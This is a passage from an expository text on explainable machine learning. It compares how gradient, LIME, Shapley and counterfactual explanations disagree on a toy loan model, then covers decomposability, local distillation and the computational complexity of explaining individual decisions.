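| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, one answer changed at a time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, all eight cases equally | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Shapley, against the average applicant | −1/12 | −1/12 | −11/24 |
| Shapley, against one successful borrower | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
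| Sufficient reasons | in one of two | in one of two | in both |
| Nearest counterfactual | no change | no change | add one |

The gradient and the nearest counterfactual leave income out. The Shapley values attribute part of the refusal to income, and income belongs to one of the two sufficient reasons. LIME includes or omits it depending on the neighbourhood. All of these calculations are correct, but "the explanation" of the refusal has no definite meaning until someone specifies the question, the applicants to compare her with, and how far from her actual case to look.

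Zeros are especially easy to misread. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) lists as a common error the belief that a feature with zero attribution is irrelevant to the prediction. The applicant's gradient for income is zero, but if she paid off her debt, a steady income alone would decide whether she got the loan.

### How often methods disagree in practice

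A toy model with three features might exaggerate the problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, checked how common it is in real work. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used tools such as LIME and SHAP at three American technology and finance companies. 22 of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

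Of the 25 interviewees, 24 thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, such as the share of their top k features that two explanations have in common. They then compared LIME, a version of SHAP, and four gradient-based methods. The data covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs, and the models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks.

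For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the exact position of fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. Disagreement was generally at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. On photographs, LIME and SHAP, which both work with patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods, which work with single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

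The measures can miss a disagreement or report one that is only apparent. With k = 1, the loan applicant's gradient and her Shapley values against the average applicant agree perfectly on the top feature, although only one of them gives income any role. Two of the measures also compare signs. They would score the same pair at zero because the guarantor gets 1 in the gradient and −11/24 in the Shapley values, even though both numbers indicate that the lack of a guarantor is the main obstacle. If the Shapley values are computed against the successful borrower instead, the guarantor drops from first place to last.

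In a further study, the researchers showed 25 people, about half of them from the earlier interviews, pairs of explanations chosen because they disagreed, and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared. Some gave reasons that had little to do with the particular case, such as how recent a method was or that people usually apply it to tabular data. Others preferred whichever explanation matched their intuition, which is worrying if the explanation is meant to show whether the model behaves as expected. Of the 14 participants who said they had met such disagreements in their own work, 86% had only rules of thumb or no clear way of resolving them. Because the figure covers only those 14 people, it is better evidence that the confusion exists than of how widespread it is.

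Even with the same method, explanations can also disagree because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models across 24 datasets and found that feature attributions could differ substantially between models with identical predictions. Attributions mostly agreed for models of the same type, but often did not for models of different types, such as trees and linear models. In the loan example, the missing guarantor accounts for 73% of the applicant's shortfall when we calculate Shapley values from the 0-or-1 score. When we calculate them from the weighted sum, which gives the same decisions, it accounts for exactly half.

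Explanations from a single method can also disagree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of models that detect floods in radar images, emphasises the choice of what replaces the parts of an image that a method removes. It advises treating strong disagreement about a prediction as a warning against relying on any single explanation, and adds that methods in close agreement can all be wrong.

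### Choosing a question before a method

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats many reported disagreements between methods as harmless, because the methods compute different quantities. If two methods differ in what they compare the input with or in how they treat missing features, "it would be strange if they agreed". The paper recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, and then comparing their other settings. It treats the problem as more serious when one method, run repeatedly with identical settings, ranks the features differently each time.

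The reply is right about the loan example. Every row of the last table follows from the same eight decisions or from the formula for the score, and anyone who knows the settings can see why the rows differ. Their disagreement isn't evidence that any row is false.

But the person who receives an explanation often does not know the settings and did not choose them. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) analysed more than 92,000 explanations and found very high disagreement between the methods. More troublingly, it found that a malicious user who has several counterfactuals to choose from can include or exclude whichever features they like. For example, a lender that would rather not encourage guarantors could truthfully tell the applicant that she needed a steady income and no debt, without mentioning a guarantor.

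A sufficient reason can also conceal discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses people without a guarantor if they have a debt or belong to a particular ethnic group, and an applicant from that group has a debt and no guarantor. The lender can truthfully give "a debt and no guarantor" as a sufficient reason for the refusal without mentioning ethnicity. The complete reason would include ethnicity, which is a good argument for requiring lenders to disclose all the sufficient reasons when there are few enough to read.

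The reply also assumes that each method answers a specific question, which Bordt and colleagues doubt. They argue that explanation methods are a kind of statistic. Each reduces a complicated function, and possibly a population and a particular input, to a few numbers, as an average reduces a set of incomes to one. A statistic is useful only if it is clear how it relates to a question people have. They think counterfactuals meet this standard, since they show what would have to change, and that anchors do too. They think feature attributions do not, because these methods are all meant to measure which features were important but give very different results, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

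They contrast this with computability. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several definitions of what a procedure can compute and then proved them equivalent, which gave people reason to think the definitions had captured the intuitive idea. Attempts to define the importance of a feature have instead produced definitions that are not equivalent.

The derivation of SHAP is only a partial defense of the method. Its defenders could argue that Lundberg and Lee derived it from properties any division of a score should have, a form of argument that Bordt and colleagues accept. But the derivation doesn't specify the comparison, and in the loan example changing the comparison alone moves the guarantor's share from −11/24 to 0. Once the comparison is stated, a Shapley value does have a clear meaning, as the average change in the expected score when an answer is revealed. Bordt and colleagues are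 also a little generous to counterfactuals. "What would have to change?" is a clear question, but it has several correct answers, and someone has to decide which changes count as small.

They advise asking which specific questions people can answer with a model, instead of asking whether it is interpretable. This applies even to models that people can read directly. Someone who inspects an additive model can see how the prediction would respond to a change in one feature, but cannot tell whether the model will discriminate against a disadvantaged group once it is in use. They would need a fairness measure for that, which is another statistic. Krishna and colleagues likewise suggest deciding on the goal of an explanation first, then choosing the method that best meets it.

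Other researchers want to use the disagreements. *XALIGN* (2026) treats them as a source of insight into the model and argues for tools that help people investigate why explanations differ. *GRANITE* looks for regions of the input space in which explanations agree. In the loan example, natural regions are people with a guarantor, people with neither a guarantor nor a steady income, and people with a steady income but no guarantor. The score is constant in the first two and depends only on debt in the third, so attributions calculated within each region no longer conflict. These regions are also the branches of the loan tree. However, every attribution within the refused applicant's region is zero, and the reason for her refusal is now that she belongs to that region.

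The most useful explanation for an applicant who wants to reapply is a few counterfactuals she could realistically achieve, while someone who suspects discrimination needs the complete reason. LIME may be enough for an engineer looking for faults like the newsgroup headers. The per-decision definition doesn't distinguish between these needs. It would be more precise to call a model's decisions explicable with respect to a stated question. If a lender tells an applicant only that she would have got the loan with a guarantor, it has answered one question correctly, but she still doesn't know whether paying off her debt would have been enough.

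## Decomposability, or understanding the parts of a model

Most of the explanations of the loan refusal depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs, so they would be the same whether a decision tree, a formula or a neural network had computed the scores. Decomposability concerns what happens between input and output. According to Lipton, it is one of three levels at which a model can be transparent, meaning that people understand how it works.

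### Lipton's three levels

Lipton calls the strictest form of transparency simulatability. A model has it if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation needed for a prediction in reasonable time. Simulatability applies to the whole model, while decomposability applies to its parts and requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model might stand for the strength of the association between a feature and the outcome. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton noted that deep neural networks had no comparable guarantee.

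"Reasonable time" is vague, but Lipton thought the limits of human cognition kept the ambiguity to a few orders of magnitude. Under any interpretation, a person couldn't work through a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough tree, in reasonable time. Such models can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A model can also be easier to understand on one level and harder on another. Neural networks tend to take raw or lightly processed inputs, which have an obvious meaning, whereas a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to predict equally well. A hospital that chooses the linear model because its training is well understood may end up with features that no doctor recognises.

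Lipton therefore warns that decomposability requires the inputs themselves to be meaningful. A reader can understand a weight of −2 on "existing debt", but not a weight of −2 on the seventh output of a preprocessing program, even though the multiplication is equally simple.

He also warns that weights can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a town has 1,000 old people, 800 of them vaccinated, and 1,000 young people, 200 of them vaccinated. Among the old, 10% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the figures are 1% and 2%. Overall, 82 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, against 56 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A linear model with vaccination as its only feature gives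 vaccination a weight of +2.6 percentage points. Adding age group as a feature changes that weight to −5.5 points.

Both weights are correct. The weight compares all vaccinated people with all unvaccinated people if the model leaves out age, but only vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same age group if age is included. An accurate explanation of one part of the model therefore has to mention the others. Someone who reads the weight on its own could conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

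### Two meanings of decomposition

In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) use "decomposable" in a second sense, for models whose output people can break down into separate contributions, one for each input variable or interaction between variables. They add that this is not quite the same as interpretability. For example, kernel models, which predict from the similarity between a new input and stored ones, are somewhat decomposable, but their components are often difficult to interpret.

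Other definitions combine the two meanings. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) requires each part to have a clear meaning and a contribution to the prediction that people can inspect in isolation. It credits these criteria to Lipton, although Lipton's definition does not mention contributions.

An additive attribution can divide up the output of a model whose parts nobody understands. In the loan example, a neural network with millions of unexplained weights would give the refused applicant the same Shapley values as the loan formula if it produced the same eight scores. As the DNA paper points out, attributions do not supply the rules or steps that the model used.

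A person can understand every part of a model and still not know how much each input contributed to an output. All three tests in the loan tree are easy to understand, but the tree contains no number for how much debt contributed to a refusal. To calculate one, an analyst has to add a convention for dividing the output among the inputs, such as Shapley values.

### Five models

Five cases show how far an understanding of the parts goes together with an explanation of one decision, or of the whole model.

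The easiest model to decompose is a small additive one. *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a system for studying nucleotide sequences that includes a classifier made of ten curves, one for each feature. The training procedure cuts each feature's range into bins and learns a value for each bin, so every curve is a series of steps. A value above zero counts towards one class, and a value below zero towards the other. The score is the sum of the ten values plus a constant. To read a curve, a biologist finds where it steps up or down and checks how many sequences support each step. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) notes that the value of a curve in such a model can be treated as the feature's contribution to the output, so the two meanings of decomposition coincide. A biologist can explain a decision by adding the ten values and the constant, and the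 whole model by showing the ten curves.

Even an additive model's parts are not uniquely determined. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) points out that many sets of curves give the same sum. Suppose a lender's curves give an applicant +0.5 for her income and −0.9 for her debt. If the lender raises the whole income curve by 1 and lowers the whole debt curve by 1, her values become +1.5 and −1.9, but nobody's score changes. Developers can remove this ambiguity by requiring each curve to average zero over the data, though that requirement is a convention.

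Correlated features cause a deeper problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome depended directly on features 1, 5 and 6, and feature 5 was roughly the square of feature 3. An additive model using features 1, 5 and 6 had a test error of 0.528, and one using feature 3 instead of 5 had an error of 0.539. Repeated training runs of the same model varied by about 0.01, so the two models predict almost equally well. Yet a reader would conclude from one model's curves that feature 5 matters and from the other's that feature 3 does. Each set of curves accurately describes its own model, but treating the curves as a description of the data confuses explaining a model with explaining the world.

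A decision tree with 10,000 nodes has about 5,000 readable tests, such as whether income exceeds £30,000, and 5,000 endpoints that each assign a final class. If the tree is well balanced, each applicant passes through only 12 or 13 tests, so a clerk could explain any decision on half a page. But each endpoint corresponds to a separate rule, and nobody can hold 5,000 rules in mind. Lipton noted that a tree's total size may grow much faster than the path that one prediction follows, and he suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on total size and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. The balanced tree is simulatable only in the second sense. If the tree is badly unbalanced, a few paths could run to thousands of tests, and those decisions would be as hard to follow as the whole tree.

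In the third case, a lender gives an outside auditor a linear model with eight features, but replaces their names with the codes F1 to F8. The auditor can work out every score exactly. If F3 has a weight of −2 and an applicant's value is 1.5, the contribution is −3, and the auditor can calculate what value of F3 would have changed the decision. But the auditor cannot tell whether F3 measures debt or the ethnic make-up of a neighbourhood. The model is simulatable but not decomposable, and the explanation of a decision rules out many other behaviours without giving the auditor any useful information about the reasons. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, exclude such cases by requiring every feature to have a meaning that needs no further explanation. Whether the model is decomposable depends on the audience,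 because an employee with the list of names could understand every feature. If the features are engineered combinations with no plain meaning, even the developers lack such a list.

A nearest-neighbour classifier has few parts to understand beyond its stored examples and its measure of distance. Guidotti and colleagues give an example with synthetic patients described by their lung capacity and the carbon monoxide in their breath. For one test patient, four of the five nearest stored patients did not have Covid-19, so the classifier predicted no Covid. A doctor can look at the five cases and check the count.

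This explanation works only if people can see what the cases have in common. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that it becomes impractical when each case has hundreds or thousands of features and nobody knows which ones matter. It can fail even with three features. A classifier that stores all eight rows of the loan table and uses one neighbour makes the same decisions as the loan model. The refused applicant's nearest neighbour is her own row, so her explanation is that someone exactly like her was refused. This is true, but it doesn't identify her income, debt or lack of a guarantor as a reason. The procedure can be stated in one sentence, but the classifier's behaviour as a whole depends on every stored example and may have no description shorter than the full list of them.

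### Local distillation

The hardest case to judge is local distillation (Craig, Huang and Panigrahi, 2026, *Interpretable AI with local distillation*). It fits a new linear model, the student, for every input, guided by an accurate but opaque model, the teacher. Only the student makes the final prediction. The method is meant to make predictions "transparent by construction", so that they need no separate explanation.

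Their running example predicts the fuel economy of cars, in miles per gallon, from eight features such as weight and model year. The teacher is TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables. For a new car x*, the method compares the teacher's prediction φ(x*) with its predictions for the training cars, and gives the training car xⱼ a weight Sⱼ proportional to

exp(−(φ(xⱼ) − φ(x*))² / σ²),

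where σ² is the variance of the teacher's predictions. Training cars therefore count as similar if the teacher expects them to have a similar fuel economy, even if they look quite different. The method then chooses the student's coefficients β to minimise

½ Σ Sⱼ (yⱼ − xⱼ·β)² + (μ / 2√n) (φ(x*) − x*·β)² + λ Σ |βₖ|,

where yⱼ is the actual fuel economy of training car j. The first term makes the student fit the similar cars. The second pulls its prediction for the new car towards the teacher's. This pull becomes stronger as μ, the linear model's error divided by the teacher's, goes up, and as n, the effective number of similar cars, goes down. The last term sets some coefficients to zero, which keeps the equation short. If the teacher is no better than one linear model for all cars, the method simply uses that model.

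On test cars, local distillation had a mean squared error of 5.59, compared with 10.81 for a single linear model and 5.25 for the teacher. Craig and colleagues also compared the methods on 17 benchmark datasets. With TabPFN as the teacher, local distillation beat the single linear model on all of them and recovered a median of 94% of the teacher's advantage. All of these tests involve predicting numbers. The paper also gives a version of the formula for classification, but the benchmarks do not test it.

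For one mid-range car, the student predicted 23.7 miles per gallon, and the true figure was 23.9. The coefficients per standard deviation were −5.11 for weight and 2.28 for model year. To see which features were reliable, the researchers refitted the student 100 times with small random disturbances. Weight stayed in the equation every time, the number of cylinders 75 times and horsepower 70 times.

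All the parts of this equation are easy to understand, and anyone can add up the contributions to the prediction. But the weight coefficient, −5.11, describes a pattern among cars with similar predicted fuel economy, and the prediction wouldn't necessarily fall by 5.11 if the car were one standard deviation heavier. A heavier car is a new input, so the teacher would make a new prediction for it, different training cars would count as similar, and the method would fit a different equation.

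Local distillation makes the last step of each prediction readable but leaves the choice of that step to an opaque model. It is like a lender whose adviser picks one of many simple scorecards for each applicant without giving reasons. An applicant can check the addition on her own card, but she can't find out why she got that card or which one she would have got with a higher income. The adviser is part of the decision function, because that function is the whole rule from input to output. Clustering the equations gives a partial view of the whole function. For the cars, it produced three groups, and the number of cylinders was a useful predictor among the least efficient cars, although the single linear model had ignored it.

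| Model | Are the parts understood? | Can people explain one decision? | Can people explain the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model with ten curves | yes | yes, by adding ten numbers | yes, with ten graphs |
| Tree with 10,000 readable nodes | yes | usually, with about a dozen tests | no, it has about 5,000 rules |
| Linear model on anonymised features | no, the features have no known meaning | the arithmetic only | the arithmetic only |
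| Nearest-neighbour classifier | yes, if the stored examples are readable | by pointing to similar cases | the procedure, but not the resulting behaviour |
| Local distillation | the student's, but not the teacher's | the final sum, but not why it has those coefficients | no |

As the tree shows, people can understand every part of a model and explain nearly every decision it makes without understanding the model as a whole. With local distillation, they can at least follow the last step of every prediction, even though an essential component of the model stays opaque.

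A company might even want to explain its decisions but keep its model hidden. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, designed explanations for lenders who must give reasons for refusals but don't want competitors to copy their models. The models are sets of rules, and an applicant fails if any rule applies to her. An explanation counts as faithful if it contains all the conditions of a rule that she meets, but it may also contain other facts about her. If the rule is "income below 5,000", the lender may say "income below 5,000 and aged 20 or under". The algorithm picks the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few other people as possible. In the loan example, the lender could tell the refused applicant that the reason was "no steady income, a debt and no guarantor", which covers only applicants identical to her. Every refusal then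 has an explanation in plain terms and outsiders learn very little about the model, but the applicant cannot tell which of the conditions mattered.

### Whether an explanation has to mention the parts

A defender of decomposability could argue that these explanations work only because they mention things people understand. Explaining a decision by pointing to an unintelligible component does not help the listener understand it. On this view, a satisfying explanation has to mention understandable parts, so a model whose decisions people can explain must be decomposable.

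Counterfactuals are a clear exception for most kinds of part. "With a guarantor, you would have got the loan" mentions one input and no parameter or calculation. It would be just as true, and just as useful to her, if the lender used a neural network that nobody could follow. The argument does establish something about inputs, because a counterfactual about F3 doesn't help someone who doesn't know what F3 is, as the auditor with the coded features found.

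The inputs don't have to be individually meaningful either. Barceló and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier that distinguishes handwritten fours from nines in images of 784 pixels. For one image of a four, the nearest counterfactual changes 13 pixels, which makes the classifier label the image a nine. Together, the 13 pixels mark the differences in shape between the two digits, though a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Guidotti and colleagues use the term "minimal interpretable unit" for the smallest thing in the data that people can understand and reason with, which in images is usually a region or an object. Lipton's definition requires an intuitive explanation of each input, which this counterfactual explanation doesn't need.

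Explaining a classification with similar examples also doesn't require describing the model's parameters or calculations. Lipton compares this to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment. One version he describes finds the training examples that most resemble an input according to a neural network's internal representation. For example, a pathologist might see that a network classified a tumour as malignant, along with images of the five most similar tumours in its training data. The pathologist could understand these images without understanding any part of the network.

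Explanation by example is a weaker exception than the counterfactual, because it leaves out why the network treats the tumours as similar. If the similarity comes from how the slides were stained, the five images may look medically convincing for the wrong reason. Defenders of decomposability are right that an explanation must be in terms people understand, but those terms can be facts about the input or whole examples rather than the model's internal parts.

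### Whether readable parts are enough

The opposite argument is that people who understand every component of a model, and how the components fit together, can explain any decision by following the calculation from input to output. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) gives a formal version, in which correct explanations of the components, combined according to the model's structure, necessarily recover its overall behaviour. It is hard to dispute that the parts determine the behaviour, but the paper measures an explanation's complexity separately from its faithfulness, and a faithful explanation can still be too complex for anyone to use.

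The length of the calculation behind a classification matters more than the size of the model. A balanced tree with 10,000 nodes uses about a dozen of them for each decision, but an additive model with 10,000 curves uses all of them every time. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, count additive models as decomposable even when they are computationally complex, because people can still inspect each curve independently. That is a fair use of the word, but an explanation made of 10,000 curves is still too long for an applicant to read. Local distillation also produced long explanations on a larger problem. When Craig and colleagues used it to predict the activity of a gene in breast tumours from that of 17,322 others, the median equation for a single patient contained 94 genes. Only about 15 of these typically appeared in more than 90% of the refits.

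Following the calculation can also give a longer explanation than necessary. Suppose the loan tree tested debt first, then the guarantor, and then income where needed. It would make the same eight decisions, but the path for an applicant with a debt and a guarantor would be "has a debt, has a guarantor, approve", although the guarantor alone was enough. Barceló and colleagues mention that problems with reading trees directly have led researchers to look for shorter explanations based on features.

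Interaction between the parts is a more serious objection. Multiplying out the loan score gives

G + I − I·D − G·I + G·I·D.

Each term is easy to read, and the second seems to mean that a steady income adds one point. But it would add nothing for the refused applicant, because she has a debt and the third term would take the point away. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the parts suggest the wrong direction. Their function is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, minus a tenth of each. Both single-feature terms slope downwards, but the output rises from 0.8 to 1.6 when x₁ and x₂ both rise from 1 to 2. Palar and colleagues make a similar point about the Lorenz system, a set of simple equations whose solutions are too complicated to grasp intuitively.

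A person with enough patience can still work through the terms for any one input, but the interactions make it hard to say which changes would have led to another result. Suppose a lender uses one linear scorecard with yes/no features. To find the fewest changes that would get an applicant approved, the lender can rank her answers by how many points each change would gain, and change them in that order until she passes. If she has to pass two scorecards, a change that gains points on one may lose points on the other, so there is no single ranking to follow.

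In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. They proved that explanations which are easy to compute for one linear model, including the smallest change that would alter its decision, become intractable for an ensemble of only two. This means that, if a standard conjecture in computer science is true, no method can find them efficiently in every case. For ensembles of many models, explanations stay intractable even if each model is tiny. But several kinds of explanation can still be computed efficiently for an ensemble of a few decision trees. Linear models and trees both have readable parts, so a developer cannot tell from readability alone which combinations will make decisions that are easy to explain.

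## Measuring interpretability by how hard decisions are to explain

The per-decision definition doesn't limit how much work an explanation may take. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) measures interpretability by that work. It compares whole classes of models, such as all decision trees, rather than individual trained models. By its definition, one class is more interpretable than another if a computer can more easily answer questions about its models' individual classifications. Requiring correct answers avoids the trivialisation problem, because software that lists every applicant's yes answers is fast but doesn't answer any of these questions.

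### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Theorists usually measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the problem's size, which here means the size of the model and its input. They treat a problem as tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square. A method that takes n² steps for n features needs 900 steps for thirty features and 3,600 for sixty. Trying every combination of n yes/no features takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about a billion for thirty features and a billion billion for sixty.

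A yes/no problem is in NP if a "yes" can be confirmed in polynomial time given the right evidence. "Could this applicant get the loan by changing at most three answers?" is such a problem, because a proposed change is easy to check by running the model. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for all, but nobody has found one. For coNP-complete problems, a "no" can be confirmed quickly with the right evidence, such as a counterexample.

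#P-complete and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. A #P-complete problem requires counting the solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. With a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution can be intractable.

### Four questions about one decision

Barceló and colleagues studied models with yes/no features and asked four questions, which they call queries:

- **Minimum change:** can changing at most k answers change the class? For the refused loan applicant the answer is yes even when k is 1, because a guarantor would be enough.
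- **Minimum sufficient reason:** do some k or fewer of her answers guarantee the class? For her, k has to be at least 2.
- **Checking a reason:** does this particular set of answers guarantee the class? "No steady income and no guarantor" does.
- **Counting completions:** given only some of the answers, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? Given "no guarantor", one of the four does.

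The queries were applied to three classes of models. Free binary decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that separate branches may rejoin. No path in them tests the same feature twice. Perceptrons are linear models with a threshold, and multilayer perceptrons are basic neural networks.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
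| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Neural networks rank worst or tie for worst on every query. The main reason is that a computer can quickly turn any logical formula into a network that computes it, so questions about networks include some famously hard questions about formulas. This agrees with the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks.

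Neither trees nor linear models are easier to explain overall. A smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for linear models, because each answer is worth a fixed number of points. In the weighted sum for the loan example, changing the guarantor answer would gain the applicant two points, and changing either of the others would gain one. If only "no guarantor" stays fixed, she could still reach one point and pass the threshold of one half. If "no steady income" stays fixed too, she can't get above zero, so those two answers are a smallest sufficient reason. Ranking answers by the points gained from changing them, then fixing them in that order until the decision can't change, works for any number of features.

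Approvals are easier to count in a tree, because a computer can add them up from the bottom. In the loan tree, the debt question leads to one approval and one refusal. The income question above it covers one approval among four kinds of applicant, and the guarantor question adds four more, which makes five. In a linear model, counting approvals means counting the combinations of weights that pass the threshold, and there is no known shortcut. The table makes this problem look worse than it is, though. Barceló and colleagues also proved that counting takes polynomial time for linear models whose weights are small whole numbers, and that a close approximation is quick to compute for any linear model. Under standard assumptions, neither result holds for neural networks.

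The NP-complete entry for decision diagrams, which applies even to ordinary trees, is also a limited problem, because it concerns finding the shortest sufficient reason, which an applicant may not need. The path an applicant takes through a tree is already a sufficient reason, and a computer can shorten it by dropping conditions one at a time, as long as the rest still guarantee the decision. The result contains no unnecessary conditions, but it depends on the order in which the computer tries to drop them. For the refused applicant, trying income first leaves "a debt and no guarantor", and trying debt first leaves "no steady income and no guarantor". In a large tree, one order might end with ten conditions and another with three.

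### One decision or all of them

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) showed in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that, for some questions, explaining one decision is no easier than explaining the whole model. The case for the per-decision definition relies on it being easier. They defined a global sufficient reason as a set of features whose values, whatever they are, determine the class of every input. A lender that knew such a set could delete every other column from its application form without changing any decision. In the loan model, the only global sufficient reason is all three features, since each is decisive for at least one applicant.

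| Finding the smallest sufficient reason | For one decision | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Perceptrons | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptrons | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For trees and neural networks, the global question is easier, partly because one decision can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient reasons. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision, but would not if any value were dropped. Suppose a lender asks thirty yes/no questions and approves anyone with at least fifteen yeses. If an applicant answers yes to all thirty, any fifteen of those answers form a minimal sufficient reason, so the approval has 155,117,520 of them. In the worst case, the number grows roughly as 2ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of features.

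By contrast, every model that doesn't give all inputs the same class has exactly one minimal global reason. Suppose that two sets of features, A and B, are each enough to settle every decision. If two applicants agree on the features that A and B share, a third could match the first on A and the second on B. The third must then get the same decision as each of them. So the first two get the same decision, which means the shared features are enough on their own. A computer can therefore drop unneeded features one at a time in any order and always reach the same answer.

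The argument holds only if the third applicant is a legitimate input. If a lender's files contain a second column that always matches the guarantor column, and the decision depends only on whether the applicant has a guarantor, then either column determines every real decision, and the third applicant, who has a guarantor according to one column but not the other, never appears.

Uniqueness helps only if each step is easy to check. For a tree, a computer can check each pair of endpoints for an approval and a refusal that applicants with the same answers on the chosen features could reach. A tree with 5,000 endpoints has about 12.5 million pairs, which is manageable. Linear models are harder to check globally. Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least 100 points, every question is worth a whole number of points, and one question is worth a single point. That question matters only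 if some combination of the others adds up to exactly 99. Finding such a combination is the subset-sum problem, an NP-complete problem that Bassan and colleagues used in their proof.

These results weaken the premise that single decisions are easier to explain, but the two kinds of reason give different information. A global reason identifies the features that matter to at least one decision. The refused applicant can't learn from it which of her answers led to her refusal, and in the loan example the lender learns only that no column is useless.

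### Reasons that hold most of the time

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) accept that strict global reasons may include nearly every feature. They study reasons that only have to hold with a chosen probability δ, much as anchors do. For one decision, this is the probability that the class stays the same when the remaining features vary, which is averaged over all inputs for the whole model.

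In the loan example, the global figure is the chance that an applicant gets the same decision as a random other applicant who matches on the chosen features. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, this chance is 17/32, or 53%, with no features chosen. It rises to 56% with income alone and 81% with the guarantor column alone. At δ = 0.8, the guarantor column is therefore a global reason by itself, and it is much more informative than a list of all three features.

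Adding a true fact about an applicant can lower the probability of a single decision. Suppose a model approves an applicant with a guarantor, a debt and no steady income. It approves five eighths of all applicants but only half of those without a steady income, so including her lack of steady income makes approval less likely. A procedure that drops features one at a time can therefore stop too early, at a set from which it could still remove two features together but neither one alone. The global average never falls when features are added, so the same procedure always ends with a minimal global reason.

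This matters more than uniqueness. When δ is below 1, a model can also have exponentially many minimal global reasons, but finding one takes polynomial time for a decision tree with independent features. Finding a minimal reason for a single decision of the same tree is NP-hard. The 2026 paper proves the same contrast for neural networks and large collections of trees when the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. This limits the result, because the global guarantee then covers only the cases in the dataset, not every possible input.

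### Ensembles, additive models and realistic inputs

In 2025, Bassan and colleagues also measured how much harder decisions become to explain when developers combine models into ensembles. Checking a reason takes polynomial time for one tree but is coNP-complete for an ensemble of trees, and counting completions goes from polynomial to #P-complete. Their methods for most queries take roughly mᵏ steps for k trees with m endpoints each. Three trees with 100 endpoints each need about a million steps, while a hundred trees with ten endpoints each need 10¹⁰⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones for developers who care about explanations, though a person who wants to read the trees might prefer many shallow ones. Combining neural networks doesn't make decisions harder to explain in this sense, because the combination is itself a larger neural network.

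Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that how hard it is to explain an additive model's decisions depends on its inputs and curves. To find the smallest sufficient reason, a computer needs the highest and lowest value of each curve, and can then rank the features as it would in a linear model. If each feature takes only a few listed values, the computer can try them all, even when a neural network computes the curve. If a feature can take any value in a range, finding the highest and lowest values is still easy for splines, which are smooth curves made of simple pieces, but intractable for curves computed by neural networks or boosted trees. Dividing features into bins, as many developers of additive models already do, can therefore make explanations feasible.

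The same paper shows that the difficulty of an explanation depends on whether it explains a model's score or its class. An additive model's score is a sum, so a computer can calculate the Shapley values one feature at a time, in polynomial time if the features have few values. The class depends on whether that sum passes a threshold, which makes the features' contributions depend on one another, and calculating the Shapley values becomes #P-complete.

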